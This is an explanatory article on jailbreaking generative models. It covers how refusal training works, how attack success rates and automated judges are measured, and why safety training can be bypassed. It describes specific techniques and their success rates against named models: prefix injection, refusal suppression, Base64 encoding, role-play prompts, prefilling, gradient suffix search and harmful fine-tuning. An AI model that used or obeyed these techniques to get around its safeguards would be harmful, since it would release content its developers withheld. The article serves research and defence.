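# Adversarial prompting of generative models: eliciting false content, toxic content and training data

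## What adversarial prompting is

Adversarial prompting means writing inputs that make a generative model produce output its developer intends it to withhold. The model may generate text or images, and the input, or prompt, is whatever the user types or uploads. An attacker might try to get a chatbot to produce a fabricated news story, abuse about a religious group, or a private address from a web page in its training data. Companies and researchers write such prompts to find weaknesses before other people do, a practice known as red teaming. Others do it for amusement or because they want the output. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse.

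### How a language model comes to refuse

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. A whole reply comes about in this way, one token at a time. The probability of a text of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

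$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has written. Controlling the early text therefore changes the probability of everything that follows, and most attacks rely on this.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in large models are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text, taken largely from the internet. That text includes cookery and chemistry, but also conspiracy theories, slurs and people's contact details. A model that predicts the text well has learned something from all of these, and its weights store some passages so closely that a prompt can make the model reproduce them word for word (memorisation).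 In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the United States standards institute NIST (2025) describes the result as a range of capabilities and tendencies, some of them harmful or unwanted by the developer.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, the team at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 further, in three steps, to produce InstructGPT. First, hired labellers wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, labellers ranked alternative replies to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which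 reply a labeller would prefer. Third, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts to adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA benchmark, but it produced only about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output.

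Refusal training applies the same methods to requests for which the preferred reply is to decline. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a developer has trained a model to avoid, such as creating misinformation, aiding crime and leaking personal information. Such training has a real effect. The paper cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But refusal training changes how likely the model is to write certain things without removing what pretraining put into the weights, and NIST warns that attackers can target the training stages after pretraining to recover harmful capabilities. Those stages are also far smaller than pretraining, and *Jailbroken* traces part of the problem to that imbalance. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise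 says that safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

### From request to reply

In a commercial product, the developer or the company deploying the model puts a system prompt before the user's message. This prompt contains standing instructions about the model's role, its tone and the subjects to avoid. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), write the whole input as a context $C = \langle s, u, d\rangle$, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* any further material, such as a retrieved document or a web page. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as material to work on. They also compile a rough order of authority from vendors' documents. The developer's hard rules rank highest, followed by system prompts and then the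 user's message, which has middling authority. Web pages and retrieved files have none.

The model has to infer this ranking because the system does not enforce it. NIST notes that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and it compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Many products also run safety filters, which are separate classifiers. One may check the user's message before the model reads it, and another may check the reply before the user does. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, group filters and system messages together as "guardrails". For an attacker they are different obstacles, because a system prompt is only more text in the model's context, while a filter is a separate program that can block the message or the reply. An outsider often cannot tell which layer stopped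 an attack. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found that most of the jailbreak prompts they had collected hardly worked on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, and they could only infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard.

### The formal definition of a jailbreak

Suppose that the developer of a cooking assistant has trained it, for whatever reason, to refuse every question about custard. The plain request *P*, "How do I make custard?", gets a refusal. An attacker replaces it with a transformed request *T*(*P*), say for a short scene in which a pastry chef teaches an apprentice to make custard. The model *M* reads *T*(*P*) and writes a reply. A judge, who may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether that reply fulfils *P*. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, define success as

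$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P)),\,P\big)=\text{true}$$

The judge never receives *T*(*P*), because the transformation may change the wording so much that the intent no longer shows. In the custard case, a judge who went by *T*(*P*) could count a lively scene in which the apprentice burns his sleeve and nobody mentions eggs as a success, though it gives away nothing, and could reject a full recipe written as a plain list, though it is exactly what the developer wanted to withhold. When Hong and colleagues had an automated judge rescore the same replies using a different description of the requested behaviour, the measured success of the attacks changed.

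The definition also requires that the model would refuse *P* if asked directly. Wei and colleagues enforced this on their larger test set by keeping only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer. They classed each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear. A reply was unclear if the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic, for example by giving instructions for a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. They did not grade replies for accuracy, so a confident but useless answer to a prohibited request still counted as a successful jailbreak. These choices directly affect the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the prohibited output.

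Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents*, offer a different formalisation, in which the attacker looks for the input that makes one particular output most probable:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x} P\big(M(x)=y_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

This formula suits automated search because it gives an algorithm a number to maximise. It is too narrow as a definition, since an explanation can be worded in thousands of ways and the formula counts only one. It also doesn't require that the model would normally refuse, so getting a weather report from a willing model would qualify.

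### False, toxic and private output

The judge has to check different things for different kinds of harm. False content is harmful because it misrepresents the world, so the judge has to compare it with the facts. An invented account of a vaccine's side effects can read exactly like a true one, and a judge who does not know the facts cannot tell them apart. Such content is misinformation whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation when somebody makes or spreads it deliberately.

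Toxic content harms people by being offensive, largely regardless of whether it is true. People can usually judge it from the text or picture alone, but they disagree about what is hateful or threatening. Researchers therefore often rely on a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text toxic.

Privacy and copyright harms depend on where the text came from. A phone number that the model made up is usually just a string of digits, but the same digits are a leak if they come from a training document about a real person. Similarly, a page of good prose is a problem if it is copied from somebody's novel. To identify these harms, the judge has to compare the output with the training data or another copy of the source, and developers seldom publish their training data. Scoring replies only for being on topic, as Wei and colleagues did, is therefore a poor measure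 of extraction, the recovery of memorised training text, because extraction succeeds only if the output matches a real record.

The word "jailbreak" also fits training-data extraction less neatly. Models memorise data during pretraining, so a model with no refusal training can still leak it. A prompt that elicits the leak is adversarial, even though the model has no refusals to bypass.

### What the attacker can see and change

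A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies. Wei and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who types into a chat window, cannot alter the system prompt or earlier messages, and may use each reply to improve the next attempt. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the probability of a chosen output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Hong and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who gets some information beyond the replies, such as token probabilities.

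Keeping a model's internals closed gives it limited protection, because attackers can develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when the prompt works on both. Most of the attack methods that Xu and colleagues list don't require access to the model's internals.

All these attackers change only the prompt, which separates their attacks from three related techniques. In prompt injection, as most people understand it, the instruction sits in material that the model reads for someone else. For example, the cooking assistant summarises a web page that contains an instruction to end every answer with praise for a certain brand of flour, and the assistant follows it. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is typically the attacker, a contrast that *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)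 also draws.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are used inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote a post headed "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing people confuse them, and Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among the strategies used in jailbreak prompts. Damianakis and Psounis offer the clearest rule. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, regardless of whose text contains the attack, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, regardless of the goal. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules without attacking the model's safety training. A role-play prompt sent to a model without a system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. A user who types a prompt that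 overrides the system prompt to get prohibited content has done both.

Fine-tuning attacks change the model's weights. Someone with a copy of the cooking assistant, or access to a service for customising it, can train it further on a few hundred custard questions with full answers. The assistant will then answer a plain custard question without a clever prompt.

Data poisoning happens before or during training. For example, a prankster could fill the web with pages claiming that custard contains no eggs, and a model trained on them could repeat the claim to users who asked in good faith. NIST classifies the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as data poisoning. Tay updated itself from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft took it down after less than a day. The messages that spoiled Tay changed the model for everybody, though they may look like adversarial prompts. An attacker can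 also combine poisoning with prompting by poisoning the data so that a chosen word later acts as a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests.

### Early history

Adversarial inputs are older than chatbots. Through the 2010s, researchers looked for small changes to an image or a sentence that would make a classifier err, usually one input at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, asked whether a single short string could cause errors on any input. With white-box access, they repeatedly replaced tokens in the string, using the model's gradients to choose the replacements. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

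They then applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of that year, with racist text as the target. In the 117-million-parameter version, the resulting six-token string led to explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, which the team judged themselves. An ordinary word from the string, used alone, did so in 2 of 100, so the subject matter was not the cause. The string also transferred to the 345-million-parameter version, where it led to racist statements 58% of the time. GPT-2 had no refusal training to defeat, so this was not a jailbreak, but the work used a universal prompt, gradient search and transfer between models, as later attacks on chatbots would.

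Ordinary users wrote the jailbreaks that made adversarial prompting widely known. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to share prompts that asked it to play a character free of its rules. The best known was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". These prompts were in readable English and required no access to the model's weights. They also suited many different requests, so other users could copy and reuse them.

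Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. The people sharing them had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of regular prompts, and came from 803 accounts. Of those accounts, 632 posted a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The count excludes jailbreaks that people did not share. From September 2023, sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to prompt-sharing websites, which supplied over three quarters of new jailbreaks in the following months.

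## How attack success is measured

To measure an attack success rate (ASR), a researcher tests *n* requests and allows up to *k* replies to each. Write $J(q_i, y_{it})=1$ if the judge accepts reply *t* as fulfilling request $q_i$, and 0 otherwise. Then, in a definition close to the one that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use,

$$\text{ASR}_{J,k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\text{ for some }t\le k\big]$$

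The formula counts a request as a success if the attack gets at least one answer to it, so an attack that gets one answer and 99 refusals scores the same on that request as an attack that gets 100 answers. The rate therefore depends on the number of attempts per request, as well as on the requests and the judge.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether safety filters are running. When they are, the ASR measures the whole product rather than the model alone. Filters don't reduce the ASR by a fixed proportion. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks, the filter model Llama Guard removed 99% of one attack's successes against Mistral-7B but only 21% of another's.

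### The choice of requests

AdvBench, a set of 520 requests from 2023, was written largely by a language model and is repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it, so that subject alone can move the attack success rate (ASR) by almost five percentage points. They also found questions in other sets that no model could answer, such as one that asks whether "these symptoms" mean cancer without naming them.

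Some test requests aren't harmful. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, compared 17 attacks on 160 questions in 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the questions included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten questions on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. Without any attack, the measured success rate on the full set was 31% for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B, partly because the models were answering ordinary questions.

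Two test sets became standard in 2024. HarmBench has 400 requests and includes its own judge, a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes JailbreakBench and reports each attack's ASR, as judged by Llama-3-70B, and the average number of queries and tokens it used.

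Academic work in 2026 still uses these sets. Xu and colleagues ran their main evaluation on HarmBench, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used 100 HarmBench requests. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench without the duplicates. Public test sets become less useful with age because developers can train new models on them. Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether exposure to HarmBench explained the better results of newer models, and concluded that it did not.

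### The number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all *k* fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within }k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 (*p* = 1%) has about a 63% chance of producing the output at least once in 100 attempts (*k* = 100), because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37.

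Nguyen and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B and 50 plain requests, without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. They then took 100 replies per request, using the default settings of the software that ran the model. A language-model judge recorded at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one team member, reading the replies informally, put the figure at about 42%.

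The formula fails when attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal to make later attempts more likely to succeed. A model set to pick the most probable token every time gives the same reply to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt does not improve the chance of success.

The formula also overstates the ASR for repeated attempts whenever requests differ in difficulty and *p* is an average across them. Suppose that, out of a hundred requests, an attack succeeds 10% of the time on each of ten and never on the other ninety. Its average success per attempt is 1%, so the formula gives an ASR of 63% for 100 attempts at each request. The actual ASR would almost certainly be 10%, because the attack would succeed at least once on each of the ten requests and never on the rest.

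This effect appeared when Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of Llama 2, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. With one reply per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 49 replies per request, it rose with the temperature. The average chance of success per reply had barely changed, but more requests now had a small chance instead of practically none, and over 49 replies a small chance per reply adds up to a large chance of at least one success.

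Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B for their method, which samples replies under many generation settings, and 31% for GCG, a gradient-based search. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. They also asked Llama 2 7B each question from *JailbreakRadar* 50 times, at a high temperature and with no attack, and got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The best attack in *JailbreakRadar* had scored 88% in about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60%. A new attack that takes many attempts should at least beat the plain request repeated as many times.

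### The judges and their errors

The cheapest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled replies, general language models given written grading instructions, and people. Nguyen and colleagues applied the three automated kinds to eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. The table gives the pooled attack success rate (ASR) for four of the attacks, over 50 requests to each model.

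| Attack | Refusal keywords | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR (a second model keeps rewriting the request) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks when success is judged by keywords and last when it is judged by a language model. The team read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success. Keyword matching can also miss successes, since a reply may apologise and then answer anyway. For PAP on Vicuna, the success rate was 92% by keywords and 100% by the language model.

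A classifier's judgements depend on its training examples. The classifier in the table counted no DeepInception attacks as successful, perhaps because it had not learned to recognise prohibited content inside a story. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Huang's team, who trained this classifier, found that it flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835, so about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless by the human vote. Its recall was 0.974, so it missed fewer than 3% of the real successes. Three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The judge with the lowest recall missed 94% of the successes, so any attack it scored would look weak.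 Xu and colleagues found that when language models disagreed with people, the models had often relied on surface cues, such as a reply that opens with "sure", or misjudged harmful content inside fiction.

Human judgments are the reference for all these comparisons, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and they depend on what the researcher asks. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how useful a reply would be to an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labellers rate whether the model complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A confident but useless recipe therefore counts as a success in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but is close to a failure by Souly and colleagues' standard.

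### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because they suspected that many reported jailbreaks produced nothing useful. One earlier paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies.

The benchmark has 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The team checked that current models refused each request and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The second condition lets a judge check the reply against known facts.

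The StrongREJECT judge is a language model that first decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0). It then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. A reply with *s* = 3 and *c* = 5 scores 0.75. The team also trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to imitate these scores so researchers can run the judge on their own hardware.

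In one test of automated graders, five people rated each of 1,361 replies from four models, and the median of their ratings served as the human score. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, StrongREJECT by 0.012 and HarmBench's classifier by 0.013. OpenAI's moderation filter, used as a judge, underestimated it by 0.16.

The team then asked why so many replies were neither refusals nor useful. A poor reply from a safety-trained model might be a half-hearted refusal, so they needed tests where the model had no reason to refuse. First they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developer had trained away its refusals. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Then they wrapped 171 harmless exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the jailbreaks that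 best avoided refusals tended to lower the score. An unusual encoding or a rare language can get a request past refusal training but make it harder for the model to answer well.

This tendency has exceptions. PAIR and PAP, which reword requests in ordinary language, produced useful answers. Most jailbreaks were much weaker than their inventors had claimed, but the models were still vulnerable to an attacker who tried all 37. Taking the best of them for each request gave average scores of 0.95 on GPT-4o and 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B.

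### Measuring the judge

The effect of a judge's errors on the ASR is easy to work out for one reply per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The expected measurement is

$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. The models are equally safe, but the first looks safer because of its style of reply.

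False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate α is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% will report a rate of about 11%, nearly all of it from false positives. More attempts make this worse, since each harmless reply is another chance for the judge to report a false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that samples many variants of a prompt, owed much of its measured success to such mistakes.

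The same audit collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's small classifier had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). Four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance on average. The sample was deliberately hard, since it included only replies that one classifier had already flagged, so the results do not measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary replies. StrongREJECT had agreed well with people in 2024, but that agreement did not carry over to these replies, which were produced by heavy automated search.

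One common measure of a judge's reliability is the gap between the ASR from human labels and the ASR from the judge:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=|\alpha_{\text{human}}-\alpha_{\text{judge}}|$$

Xu and colleagues report a gap of 0.34 percentage points for a judge made of several language-model agents that check one another, 8.33 for Llama Guard, and 11.66 for a single language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict. But a judge can have a small gap and still make many errors. If it wrongly accepts ten replies and wrongly rejects ten others, its gap is zero.

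Fleiss' kappa works reply by reply. It compares the observed agreement between judges, $\bar A$, with the agreement $\bar A_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar A-\bar A_e}{1-\bar A_e}$$

If 90% of verdicts are "failure", two judges who assigned verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44. Xu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.80 for both Llama Guard and the multi-agent judge, compared with 0.84 for people. Kappa measures consistency, and judges who share a bias can agree on the wrong answer. The multi-agent judge was also 47 times slower than Llama Guard and used 18 times as many tokens.

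### Transfer, stability and cost

The transfer rate is the ASR of prompts developed on one model and used on another. The transfer ratio is that rate divided by their ASR on the original model. One method can have a higher transfer rate than another but a lower ratio. In Xu and colleagues' tests, prompts from an automated search called LLM-Adaptive transferred 43% of the time, with an average ratio of 0.46. Prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces, transferred 11% of the time, but with a ratio of 2.62. DrAttack's prompts did better on the new models than on the originals, probably because some of the originals, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much stronger refusal training.

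Stability is the standard deviation of an attack's results over repeated trials, so a low value means the attack is consistent. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of twelve questions. LLM-Adaptive averaged 0.03. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it in another task, averaged 0.44, although it had the highest average ASR of the 13 attacks. Stability has to be read alongside ASR, because an attack that fails every time also scores zero.

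Researchers usually measure the resources an attack uses in tokens or time. Against Llama 3 8B, the averages ranged from about 900 tokens and 15 seconds for CodeAttacker, which fills in a template, to 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes for LLM-Adaptive. Two attacks that get the same number of replies from the target can still differ widely on these measures, because one may make many calls to a helper model between replies.

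### One attack under two protocols

Nguyen and colleagues ran DeepInception on Vicuna 7B twice, with the same 50 requests and the same language-model judge. The attack success rate was 32% with one reply per request and 66% with five. Both protocols are reasonable, since a user might try once or ask for four more replies. If every request had a 32% chance of success each time, five replies would have given about 85%. A rate below 85% would be expected if some requests were much harder than others, but the team did not repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance.

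The change also reversed a ranking. A rival attack that keeps rewording the request had scored 64%, 32 points ahead of DeepInception, when it was allowed five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When it was limited to a single search, so that it too had at most five replies, it scored 16%, 50 points behind DeepInception.

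## Why safety training can be bypassed

Refusal training leaves in place what a model learned in pretraining, so an attacker only has to find a prompt that makes a prohibited reply likely again. Wei and colleagues proposed that such prompts exist because of competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and later work often starts from these two explanations.

### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and avoid restricted content. These aims are compatible for most requests. A competing-objectives attack makes them conflict, so the model can refuse only by writing something that the rest of its training made very unlikely.

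In an attack that Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, the attacker tells the custard-refusing assistant to open its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement and then answer the question. The cheerful opening is harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. Once the assistant has written that sentence, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because people who write "with pleasure" seldom decline in the next sentence. A related attack, refusal suppression, forbids the phrases that refusals usually contain.

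Part of the conflict comes from the training method. The reinforcement learning objective used to train InstructGPT rewards preferred replies, but it also penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting pretraining text. A larger model trained with the same objective has the same conflict.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, an encoding that turns the word "custard" into "Y3VzdGFyZA==". Large models learn Base64 from internet text and can follow instructions written in it, but refusal training probably includes few or no such requests.

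This explanation implies that an attack works only if the model is capable enough to follow it. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 3% of the test requests in Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the request. The more capable GPT-4 fulfilled 34%. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but Wei and colleagues warned that a later model might read it fluently. Each new skill that refusal training does not cover gives attackers another way to bypass that training.

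### How well the two modes predicted success

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, including the plain request as a control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, took one reply to each prompt at temperature 0, and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests that each of two models fulfilled.

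| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with its rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |
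| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |

The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives. A prompt that dictates an agreeable opening worked on about seven of the 32 requests, while a similar prompt that dictates a neutral greeting worked on about two. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression eliminated its effect. The numbers are small, but the differences are in the direction that the explanation predicts.

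Combining the two modes worked even better. On Claude, a prompt that combined three methods had a higher success rate than the three methods' separate rates added together. With a larger combination, GPT-4 fulfilled 93% and Claude 87% of 317 further requests that the team had not looked at while designing the attacks. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model.

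The two modes were less useful for predicting which attacks would work on which models. AIM was among the best attacks on GPT-4, but it and the other role-play prompts failed every time on Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request inside these prompts. Targeted training can therefore block one kind of attack while leaving the model vulnerable to others that exploit the same conflict.

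These explanations also risk being circular. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their refusal-training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Without that data, anyone can call a successful attack in an odd format "mismatched generalisation" after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the two modes a prominent hypothesis but still considered the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood.

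### Shallow safety training

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in a reply safety training takes effect. They found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then gave the same requests to the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, with and without supplying the first words of the reply. Without them, the base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model's training data contains many refusals, so it can continue one without safety training. A developer could therefore make the model look safe just by training it to begin its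 replies with a refusal.

To find out whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, the team compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, on harmful answers that they had prepared in advance. At position *k*, both models read the request *x* and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and each gives a probability to every possible next token *v*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

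$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so safety training can make a harmful answer very improbable by suppressing only the first token. The usual training methods do little to suppress the later ones. Human labellers don't write examples in which an answer starts to explain a crime and then breaks off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once these all open with a refusal, the model almost never produces the half-finished harmful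 answer that would be penalised.

If safety training is this shallow, anything that changes the opening of a reply should defeat it. Qi and colleagues tested this with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Llama 2 7B Chat completed the harmful answer 42% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57% after forty. Shallow training could also explain why attackers succeed by searching for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely, or by sampling repeatedly until a reply skips the usual apology. It could explain fine-tuning attacks too. When the team trained the model on 100 harmful examples, its behaviour changed most at the first tokens, and six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

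#### Training the model to recover

To address this weakness, Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each a harmful request followed by a refusal. In half of them, they inserted 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the answer breaks off abruptly. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. GCG here searches for a suffix to add to the request.

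| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the team's requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on the team's requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later tokens rose as intended, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The prefilling result slightly overstates the model's robustness, because the test used prefixes of up to 40 tokens and the training covered prefixes of up to 100. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

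To address that problem, the team proposed a training objective that lets a customer fine-tune a model but resists changes to the first five tokens of its replies. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time under this objective, compared with 88.9% under the standard one. The model learned harmless tasks nearly as well under the new objective, though its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% rather than 41.7%.

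Later work suggests that the depth of safety alignment depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with standard preference training on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. It was also more robust to prefilling.

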